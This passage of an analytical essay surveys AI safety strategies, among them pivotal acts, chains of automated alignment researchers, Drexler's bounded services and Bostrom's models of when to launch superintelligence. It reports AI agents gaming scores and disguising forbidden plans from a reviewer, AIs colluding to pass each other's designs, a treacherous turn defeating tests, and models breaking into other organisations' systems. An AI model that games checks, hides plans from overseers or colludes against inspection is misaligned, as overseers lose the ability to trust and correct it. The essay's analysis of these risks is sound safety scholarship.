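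That last step doesn't hold as a general rule, because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. A computer, for example, can verify a mathematical proof that no person could have written. A plan to disable the world's chips is harder to check than a proof because its effects depend on how machines, companies and armies respond. People could understand every line of it and still miss what it would do. Yudkowsky has not proved that no weak pivotal act exists, but anyone who wants to rely on one should be able to name it.

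### Critch's objection

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, thinks the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he imagines a company that intends to shut down its competitors by hacking them, sabotaging their hardware or threatening them. It would have to hire people who could tolerate that, and they would find it hard to cooperate with outsiders or trust new colleagues. Rivals would hear about the plan from former employees, fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and race harder to build powerful AI first. If the company did succeed in building it, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

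Critch accepts that one safe AI is not enough if the world lets unsafe projects continue, but he denies that the company with the safe AI must be the one to stop them. He argues that before the company has an AI that powerful, it will probably have weaker systems that surprise people, and it can show these to influential outsiders who had not taken the danger seriously. Those outsiders can then help with regulation. The talks between governments that followed the accidents of 2026 partly support his argument.

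In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes reaching the same result through many institutions instead. He gives the example of an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers that appear to be running rogue AI. One company could impose this on the world, but Critch thinks it would be safer for several states and companies to build it in parts, each within its own territory, because the changes would come piecemeal.

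Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounds mild only because it is vague. He asked who would run the pulse devices and what would happen to a country that refused to let anyone monitor its computers. Another reader pointed out that a false alarm might amount to firing a missile, possibly at a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia. Critch's process could therefore involve as much force as Yudkowsky's act. The two differ in who authorises it, much as a police raid differs from a break-in by a rival firm. This difference matters a good deal for whether other countries panic, but it also makes the process slower, and Critch doesn't claim that humanity will manage it.

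### The chain of helpers

The other main plan, which OpenAI made famous, is to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level and then run many copies of it. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to pursue this plan. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning a superintelligence.

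The plan goes like this:

1. People build an AI that can do alignment research about as well as they can, and check that it isn't scheming.
2. Many copies of it work out how to align a somewhat stronger AI.
3. People check the results and use them to train the stronger AI.
4. The stronger AI takes over the research and does the same for its own successor, and so on up to ASI.

The team's best-known experiment, from December 2023, tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger system. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as good as GPT-2, which made many mistakes. With extra techniques, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, far better than its teacher but below its own best. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had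 come second to "shiny products".

For the plan to work, safety research has to speed up at least as much as the rest of AI research. *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* treats keeping the two in proportion as the central question, and a simple calculation shows why it is difficult. Suppose that only people can do a share $h$ of the work, and AI does everything else $k$ times as fast as people would. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

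$$\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/k}$$

The figures below are invented. They assume that safety research needs more human judgement than capability research does.

| | Capability research | Safety research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share that only people can do ($h$) | 5% | 20% |
| Speed-up of everything else ($k$) | 20 times | 20 times |
| Overall speed-up | about 10 times | about 4 times |
| Time to do what used to take a year | 5 weeks | 12 weeks |

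Adding more helpers wouldn't fix this, because as long as people had to do a fifth of the safety research, it could go at most five times faster. The company would have to find ways to rely less on human checking, or slow its capability research.

There is some reason to expect such a difference. A reader of Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* pointed out that companies can measure capability by revenue or by how many chips the world produces, whereas measuring alignment depends on human judgement, which may be faulty. Also, a failed attempt to build a more capable model costs only money, and the company can try again.

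Errors could enter at any step in the chain. The first helper might have a hidden goal and pass it on to its successor. An honest helper could also misunderstand the problem, design a training method based on that misunderstanding, and write the tests that the next system has to pass. If each handover has a 95% chance of going right, independently of the others, a chain of ten has only a 60% chance ($0.95^{10}$). Later helpers might notice earlier mistakes, which would improve the odds. But *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that the handover could seem fine at first and make people complacent, when they already aren't very good at catching errors in models' output.

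### The August 2026 experiment

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, is the most direct test so far of AI as an alignment researcher. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. It followed *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), which describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help.

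Chen and colleagues chose ten faults: sycophancy, jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in data, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The copies read a survey of past research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. They shared results on a forum and continued for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a second Claude system read their code to enforce this.

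A method's score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed. For example, a method that raised a model from 0.4 to 0.7 out of 1 closed half the gap. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve even one benchmark. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

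The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. They also improved results for all ten faults on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models did better in almost every case.

The general-ability check was fairly loose. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them, and the samples were so small that a method could lose that much and still pass. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

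They then compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average and had each published on one of the faults. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

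Chen and colleagues don't call this a direct comparison, because the people could not test their ideas and try again, while the agents could do so about 150 times. The highest of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be partly luck. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compares the agents' 85% on deception with 20% for human researchers, but that 20% is the average of six people's proposals. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at only 20%.

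The last experiment is closest to the chain of helpers. Claude Sonnet 5 was asked to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it found about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for so little data, but the two models are only two points apart on the Epoch index, or about seven weeks of progress at the current rate, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that measured its success.

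Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by running the same model again in the hope of a luckier score. A few tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to hide their cheating, and a stronger agent might try harder.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) shows that AI can already do useful alignment work when somebody has written a good test for the fault. But nobody has a benchmark for faults that will first appear in stronger systems. Chen and colleagues also expect harder faults to show up only when an AI works for days at a time, which would make each experiment slow. They say alignment could then improve more slowly than capability.

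### Who checks the research?

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), argue that the chain could fail even if no helper is scheming. Much alignment research consists of what they call fuzzy tasks, which are hard to supervise, such as judging whether a set of experiments shows that a model is safe. Helpers could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety case, and people would release a dangerous system in good faith.

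Using more AI helpers is a poor defence if they all make the same mistake. In the August experiment, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same published technique. Claude models also did the research, reviewed the code, and judged the open-ended conversations. That was reasonable because the experiment also had benchmarks. Without benchmarks, a Claude reviewer might accept a bad argument for the same reason that a Claude researcher wrote it.

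In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith proposes starting with research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. Early AI systems could do an enormous amount of this research, including some on how to safely automate the more conceptual work. This order is sensible, but it depends on whether there is enough checkable research to make the rest trustworthy, and nobody knows that yet.

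People might also judge work they can't do themselves by having AIs argue about it. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization*, had one model defend a correct answer and another defend a wrong one, while a third acted as judge. When all three were GPT-4 Turbo, the judge chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 60% when the dishonest side had a stronger model and rose to 67% when the honest side did. These models are now very old and the judge wasn't human, so the exact numbers matter little. The result suggests that debate helps a judge somewhat in finding the correct answer, but that the judge can still be wrong a third of the time.

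### Many services and no single agent

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, doubts that anyone needs to build the powerful agent that these plans try to control. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job with limited resources and then stop. To develop a vaccine, one system might suggest designs, another predict side effects and a third look for mistakes in both. People would then choose between the options. AI research could work the same way, so AI could improve rapidly without any one system rewriting itself.

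Together, the services could do everything an ASI could. No single system would need sound values about the whole future, because none would be in charge of it. If this plan is stable, it is the most attractive one, because people would get most of the benefits of a mature ASI and could still correct each part.

One commercial doubt about limited systems is that a customer running a business would rather have one assistant that handles everything than coordinate fifty services. Nielsen expects developers to build agents because assistants, trading systems and military robots work "better" with more freedom to act. In 2026, AI companies already sell agents that work for hours on their own.

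The services might also stop checking each other. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that sufficiently intelligent systems would cooperate with one another and leave people out. In his example, an AI with the secret goal of making staples designs a machine, and an AI with the secret goal of making paperclips inspects it. The designer offers the inspector half the universe for approving the design. Drexler replies that people can make such deals difficult by training the systems differently, giving them no shared memory, and rewarding them for exposing each other's faults.

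Current evidence supports both of them a little. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also worked together, but only because OpenAI had failed to keep them isolated. That case is therefore stronger evidence that Drexler's precautions are hard to maintain than that they would fail if maintained.

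### Time to use the helpers

A company with AI systems that are good at helping with safety research still needs time to use them. If they make the research four times faster, a six-month lead over the nearest rival gives the company the equivalent of two years of ordinary research, half of the four years OpenAI gave its Superalignment team. But the company gets this only if it stops advancing its own models for the whole six months. Anthropic has already dropped its promise to pause in a close race. The end of the Superalignment team also suggests that a company will use computing power it has promised to safety for other work.

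Drexler's services also wouldn't stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky makes this point about weak systems in general, saying that a sponge is also very safe but does nothing to prevent this. Helpers and services would therefore work best alongside an agreement on the pace of AI development. They could also make such an agreement easier, for example by helping to design chips that inspectors can monitor, which would be a modest version of Critch's process.

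### Nielsen's case against alignment work

Even if the chain succeeded and every company had an AI that did what it was told, Nielsen would still worry about the power that ASI gives people. He imagines a doomsday cult asking an ASI for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. A real doomsday cult, Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s, and police found that it had enough sarin to kill more than four million people.

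A well-aligned AI would refuse the request. But Nielsen expects armies, open-source groups and others to want systems with fewer restrictions, and restrictions are easy to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Developers also have a clear target when they train an AI to understand the world, but people disagree about what it should refuse to do. Nielsen concludes that unrestricted systems will always be easier to build than aligned ones.

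How bad this would be depends on whether there are "recipes for ruin", cheap and easy technologies that could kill most people. Nobody knows of one. If one exists, an ASI might find it quickly, and then the AI's obedience would make little difference.

Nielsen adds that alignment research speeds all this up. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers developed it, and it made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, which helped start the current AI race. He thinks companies will always pay for alignment because customers want it, so an extra person who cares about safety should work on what the market doesn't supply, such as governance, defences against dangerous technologies, or a pause. He fears that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similar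 more likely.

The August experiment fits his account quite well. Anthropic has published the software so others can align their own models. Someone who reversed the scores could presumably use it to make a model more deceptive.

The reply Nielsen takes most seriously is that societies have always adapted to new dangers. In his example, people in 5000 BCE would have expected a thousandfold increase in everyone's destructive power to ruin the world, but law and government improved too. Fire shows that a society can live with something cheap and destructive, though the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire. Nielsen answers that those defences took thousands of years to develop, and ASI could require new ones within a few years.

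Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that a single ASI may come to dominate everything, in which case its alignment would matter more than anything else. Nielsen agrees that alignment would be necessary in that case, but still thinks plenty of other people will work on it.

That is the weakest part of Nielsen's argument. Companies will pay to make a chatbot polite. They have less reason to pay for research that matters only once a system is too strong to correct, and OpenAI let its team for that research collapse within a year. His advice is more convincing for alignment work that improves today's products than for the work that would make a chain of AI helpers safe. He is right that the chain doesn't protect anyone from its owner, or from the next group to copy it. He also admits that work on defences will increasingly need AI, so people who follow his advice will want helpers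 they can trust too.

### What would justify handing over the work

Companies have already handed much of the coding and many of the experiments to AI. This is reasonable while people can repeat an experiment and see whether it works. Letting AI decide which questions matter or whether a new model is safe would require much better evidence.

Developers could look for that evidence in cases where they know the answer and the helpers don't. They could give the helpers old alignment papers that later turned out to be wrong, choosing ones whose corrections weren't in the helpers' training data, and count how many errors the helpers find. The planted-fault test for teams that audit models would also work on human reviewers. If reviewers miss most of the subtle mistakes that developers plant in the helpers' research, their approval of the real research is only weak evidence that it's sound.

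If people check 300 randomly chosen conclusions from the early systems and find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. A project that relied on 5,000 such conclusions could still contain up to about 50 serious errors. It would need to be designed so that no single wrong conclusion could cause a catastrophe, and both people and separately trained systems would need to check the most important conclusions.

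Tests like these would have to predict what happens in real use, and at present they often don't. Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems, and the company's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* reported that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment that severe. The company has since added tests for that behaviour. People should keep the decision to train or release a stronger system, and the ability to go back to the previous one, until such checks have caught several serious faults that nobody had seen before.

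## When to go ahead

Better checks take time, and waiting for them has downsides. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a trustworthy superintelligence might cure, and every year brings some chance of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Anyone who wants to wait for safer AI therefore has to decide when to go ahead.

### Two kinds of risk

Living on a flood plain is a state risk, a small danger that adds up for as long as you stay. If the only way out is across an old bridge, crossing it is a transition risk, which you take once. Repairing the bridge first makes sense, but if the repairs take thirty years, you may well drown before they are finished. Building a superintelligence is like crossing the bridge, provided the other side is safer.

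The "time of perils" idea is that state risk is high now and would fall later. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 argument that humanity can already build doomsday technologies but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people get richer, they value another holiday less and another year of life more, so they spend more on safety. Faster growth could then shorten the dangerous period and improve humanity's long-run chances, even if it makes the next few years riskier.

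### The best moment in a simple case

Suppose you want the best possible chance of living to see a superintelligence that works out well. If its makers launch it after $t$ years, your chance is

$$S(t)=e^{-mt}\left(1-p_0e^{-kt}\right)$$

The first factor is your chance of surviving until the launch, where $m$ is your yearly risk of dying from anything else. The second is the chance that the launch doesn't kill everyone. The risk that it does starts at $p_0$, and safety research reduces it at rate $k$.

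When the accident risk has fallen to $p$, a little more waiting gains you $kp$ and costs you $m(1-p)$. The two are equal when

$$p=\frac{m}{m+k}$$

It is better to wait while the accident risk is above that level and to go ahead once it falls below. Suppose $m$ is 0.025, which corresponds to an average of 40 more years of life, and $k$ is 0.2, so that the risk falls by about 18% a year. The best time to go ahead is then when the risk has dropped to 11%, which takes about 7.5 years if it starts at 50%.

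| Years waited | Chance of surviving until launch | Accident risk at launch | Chance of seeing a good outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 93% | 27% | 67% |
| 7.5 | 83% | 11% | 74% |
| 15 | 69% | 2% | 67% |
| 30 | 47% | 0.1% | 47% |

This simplification gives no value to the years people live before the launch, so dying the day before launch counts the same as dying now. It also assumes that safety research improves at a steady rate, and nobody has measured that rate for superintelligence. The table does show that missing the best moment by a few years does fairly little harm, while waiting for almost perfect safety does a lot.

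### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom builds a series of more detailed models. He takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. In this paper he uses "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably for the system people are deciding whether to launch. Other writers have compared launching it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers the analogy of risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

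His first model has two options, launching now or never. He gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. That risk is about 0.07% a year, which works out at an average of 1,400 more years. If $x$ is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

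$$(1-x)\times1400>40$$

This holds for any $x$ below 97%. If superintelligence gave people only 60 more years instead of 1,400, the threshold would be 33%. The general formula is

$$x<1-\frac{q_0m_1}{q_1m_0}$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the quality of life before and after. If life afterwards were twice as good, the thresholds would be 98.6% and 67%.

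The 97% threshold comes almost entirely from the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing for everyone. One commenter on the forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only billionaires got the treatment. If a tenth of the population got it, average remaining life after a successful launch would be 176 years and the threshold would drop to 77%, but the other nine-tenths would be taking the risk without living any longer.

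### Choosing a date

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research continues. This model also counts the years before the launch, and the best time to launch becomes

$$t^*=\frac1k\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+k)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

With the numbers from the simple case, this gives 7.7 years instead of 7.5, so the simplification made little difference there. If the logarithm is zero or negative, the best time to go ahead is now.

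He then counts later years for less simply because they are later, discounting them at 3% a year, so a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as one today. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 years and the 40 years about 18, and the threshold for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to 44%.

Risk aversion is another reason for caution. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom models this with a standard curve on which each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before. He takes the curve's steepness, 0.26, from studies in health economics. This adjustment alone would lower the 97% threshold only to about 93%.

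The table gives his recommended waits for four combinations of starting risk and safety progress. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count years of life equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | launch now | 14.3 years |
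| Discount at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| Life afterwards is twice as good | launch now | 6.7 years | launch now | 27.1 years |
| Add risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |
| Risk of killing everyone at that last launch date | 18% | 21% | 48% | 58% |

Very fast safety progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow progress usually makes it pointless, so the best delay is longest at rates in between. Bostrom concludes that the best delays tend to be modest, even when the assumptions change. This is fair when safety improves by 10% a year. When it improves by 1%, the best choice for a starting risk of 50% ranges from launching now to waiting 29 years, depending on how much people value the distant future and how good they expect it to be.

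The last row of the table is more troubling than the dates. Even with all of Bostrom's adjustments for caution, launching in the model carries at least an 18% chance of killing everyone in each of these cases.

Bostrom also describes a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. The planner tolerates much more risk if the AI also saves lives. Both Jones's planner and Bostrom's take large gambles because the possible gains include a much longer life.

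### Hurry, then pause

In practice, safety research won't improve at a steady rate. Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until somebody has an AGI they could deploy. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before full deployment.

He expects the best progress to come early in Phase 2. Before Phase 2, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which of their findings will still apply. Once it begins, they can examine the real system under controlled conditions, raise its abilities slowly, and perhaps use it for safety work. They will try the most promising ideas first, so progress will slow as the easier problems run out.

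The table shows the rates he uses in one scenario and the resulting risk for a system that starts Phase 2 with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

| Part of Phase 2 | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| 2d | no limit | 2% | 17% after ten more years |

In the model, the best pause for this system is 1.3 years, with launch at the end of 2b and a 26% chance of killing everyone. The best pause is the same if the risk starts at 20%, and about 3.6 months if it starts at 5%. These figures come from the lengths Bostrom chose for the early parts of Phase 2. The model supports the general advice to stop waiting when progress slows down, but it can't be used to predict when that will happen.

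If people can also shorten Phase 1, doing so is often the best choice in the model. In one scenario, the risk starts at 20% and Phase 1 would normally last five years, during which safety would improve by 10% a year. The best plan is then to skip Phase 1 entirely, if possible, and pause for 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Compared with the best choice on the normal schedule, this raises the risk at launch from about 8% to about 10%, but the launch comes four years earlier, and nearly a tenth of people would otherwise have died in that time.

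People who had rushed through Phase 1 would probably not make gains in Phase 2 as large as the strategy assumes, because researchers may need those years to develop the tools for examining a dangerous system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still undergoing an evaluation, which contradicts the strategy's other assumption that a system is harmless until someone deploys it.

Background death rates could also change around the time AGI arrives. If new weapons or political turmoil doubled them, the best pause in the scenario above, with a starting risk of 20%, would fall from 1.3 years to under 7 months. Effective anti-ageing treatments would lengthen the best pause. If they cut the death rate before launch to that of a healthy 20-year-old and people discounted the future at only 1.5% a year, the best pause for a starting risk of 50% would be about 15 years.

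A commenter complained that Bostrom models these treatments but doesn't estimate how likely they are to arrive without superintelligence. Bostrom answered that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He took this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible. That possibility is also a reason to develop narrow medical AI first, since people who expected to live much longer would have more time to wait for a safer launch.

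### Why tests turn a date into a policy

A fixed date ignores whatever people learn before then. In Bostrom's testing model, the chance that a new AGI would kill everyone is unknown. It is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, so the average is 50%. Researchers test the system again each time they have reduced its risk by another fifth. Its chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time.

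Leaving aside any safety progress in the meantime, passing the first test lowers the average risk from 50% to about 20%, and passing a second lowers it to about 12%. Failing the first test raises it to about 80%. It would be foolish to fix a launch date before seeing these results. The sensible plan is a policy that depends on them, such as launching after a certain number of passes and otherwise continuing to work on safety.

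Tests can shorten the wait before launch as well as lengthen it. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because people no longer have to hold back safe systems as a precaution against dangerous ones. The average risk rises from 15% to 17%, but people are better off overall.

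All this depends on dangerous systems failing tests more often than safe ones, but a system planning a treacherous turn would not fail more often. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. A company that has already announced its launch date will find that difficult.

### The best date depends on who you are

Older people have more reason to hurry. In the simple case above, someone with about ten years left should want to launch after two years, when the risk has fallen to 33%. A child with 70 years left should wait about ten years, until the risk is below 7%. A ruler who expects to lose a war soon has a similar reason to hurry, and may be more likely to have a superintelligence to launch.

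Bostrom points out that poor or ill people also have less to lose. Many ethicists think society should give extra weight to helping the worst off, and he argues that this would move the best date earlier. One could reply that a 70-year-old has had a full life, so society should protect the young from an early gamble. Bostrom thinks people find this plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

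That study shows that old people value their own lives, but not that they would risk everyone else's lives. Bostrom accepts that a grandparent might prefer to wait for a grandchild's sake, but he thinks this roughly cancels out because young people also care about their parents and grandparents.

### Gambling with everyone's life

The 97% threshold drew some of the harshest criticism. Bostrom allows his risk figure to mean the expected share of people who die, so one commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked whether he would kill 97% of humanity for certain to give 1,400 years each to the other 3%. Almost everyone would find that monstrous, but in the first model it is exactly as good as a 97% chance that everybody dies. The commenter added that for anyone who cares at all about future generations, the 97% chance of extinction is worse, because the surviving 3% could have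 descendants.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under its assumptions, not that such a risk is acceptable. He also said that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that choosing the victims at random would still leave a very unequal result. These distinctions are reasonable, but the paper blurs them by heading its table of thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk". On his website, Bostrom writes that it is "clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise our life expectancy, but on the forum he calls this only plausible.

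Some outcomes are also worse than death. Another commenter feared that a few powerful people would align the AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If 1,400 years of servitude are as bad as 1,400 good years are good, a 10% chance of servitude counts against launching as much as a 20% chance of extinction. Bostrom's models include only good outcomes and death, so they make a launch look better than it is.

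### What people want besides more years

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström attacks Bostrom's paper for leaving out consent. He thinks that if you asked ordinary people what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000, most would find the question absurd, and few would accept even 1%. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first, though not everyone, because requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. He thinks Bostrom's silence on consent suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset".

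The surgery comparison is weakest here, because a heart patient decides for herself, and if the operation fails, the other patients on the ward survive. When a commenter made a similar objection, Bostrom answered that the patient does get the final say and that his analysis could inform the choice, whoever makes it. That defends the calculation well enough, but it doesn't justify acting on it without asking the people put at risk. A company could do so by launching a superintelligence without a vote.

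Häggström offers no survey to support his guess about what people would say. A majority that refused to launch would also be deciding for people who are dying now and might gladly take the risk. Consent is still a fair demand, because a failed launch can't be reversed later the way a refusal can.

People also want their children to do well, the world to continue, and life to remain understandable. Bostrom replied that AI could help people understand life by explaining things better, and that most of us don't understand the devices we already use. He set aside the wish for the world to continue, leaving it for a future analysis of extinction risk.

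Häggström considers that postponement unfair. He calls the paper's narrow scope "a kind of deniability clause", because Bostrom can answer any criticism of his conclusions by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. In the forum comments, Bostrom says he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it deserves enough weight to make its recommendations worth working out. He also argues that governments already spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations. A commenter replies that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

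The launch comes early in Bostrom's undiscounted model mainly because the model gives no weight to future people, and even a little concern for them delays it by years. One commenter recalculated the model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the launch moves from 8 months to about 11 years. The risk at launch drops from about 19% to about 6%, and their life expectancy is still more than 1,000 years.

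Häggström also feared that the paper would encourage people like Dario Amodei to race ahead. In September Amodei instead called on the industry to slow its pace, though that doesn't show how other companies or governments will interpret the paper.

### Whether a late pause could hold

A short pause at the right moment helps only if people can start it on time and end it when it stops being useful. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early, so that people see no benefit and refuse to pause again when it matters. It could exempt the military, which would move the research somewhere more secretive. It could also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

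Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead on extra safety work, because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he says the present lead is only a few months, too short for the 1.3-year pause that is often optimal in his model. A pause that long would require rivals to make an agreement and keep to it just when launching had become possible and most profitable. He suggests that the United States and China might both suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check. That is sensible, but it means his advice to hurry first is safe only if the two countries can arrange the agreement in advance.

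One commenter answered that most of the dangers on Bostrom's list come from failed pauses, and that a successful pause would last until people agreed it was safe to continue. This is too optimistic about how pauses end. Bostrom compares the decision to getting into cold water, where "not yet" seems right at every moment. The people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they will have little personal reason to hurry.

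If safety research keeps reducing the risk, the model's recommended wait gets a year shorter with each year that passes. Another commenter mistakenly thought that the wait would always stay the same, and so the launch would never come, because the average person always has about 40 years left. The wait stays the same only if the research achieves nothing, and the best choice in the model is then to launch at once or never.

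### Counting everyone who might ever live

An impersonal view also counts all the people who could exist in the future, so avoiding extinction matters far more than how soon a good future begins. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argued that even very long delays can be worthwhile on this view if they reduce existential risk.

Suppose a good future would last a billion years. Delaying it by a century loses one ten-millionth of it, so the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.00001 percentage points. A cut of one percentage point would justify a delay of up to ten million years.

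State risk keeps the best delay much shorter than that. The formula from the simple case still applies, but $m$ is now the yearly chance that humanity dies out, since the deaths of individuals don't end the future. If that chance is 0.1% a year and accident risk again starts at 50% and falls by about 18% a year, the best moment comes after 23 years, when accident risk has dropped to 0.5%. When only people now alive were counted, the best moment came after 7.5 years, with accident risk at 11%. The choice of whose lives to count therefore affects the best delay more than most of the refinements in Bostrom's models do.

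The billion years depend on the time of perils ending. If the chance of extinction stayed at 0.1% a year forever, even after a successful launch, humanity could expect to last only about 1,000 more years. One percentage point of extinction risk would then be worth ten years of future instead of ten million. One of the main reasons to hurry would also disappear if superintelligence didn't reduce the yearly danger. Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to help prevent wars and stop new bioweapons, but Nielsen's worry about recipes for ruin suggests that superintelligence could increase the danger.

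Accident risk may not fall over time. If safety research made no progress, then under the simple model it would be best to launch at once, however dangerous the system was, because a constant background risk will eventually kill everyone anyway. That conclusion could change if people reduced the background risk in other ways, such as better protection against pandemics and fewer nuclear weapons, which would make it safer to wait even if nobody ever found a safe way to build a superintelligence.
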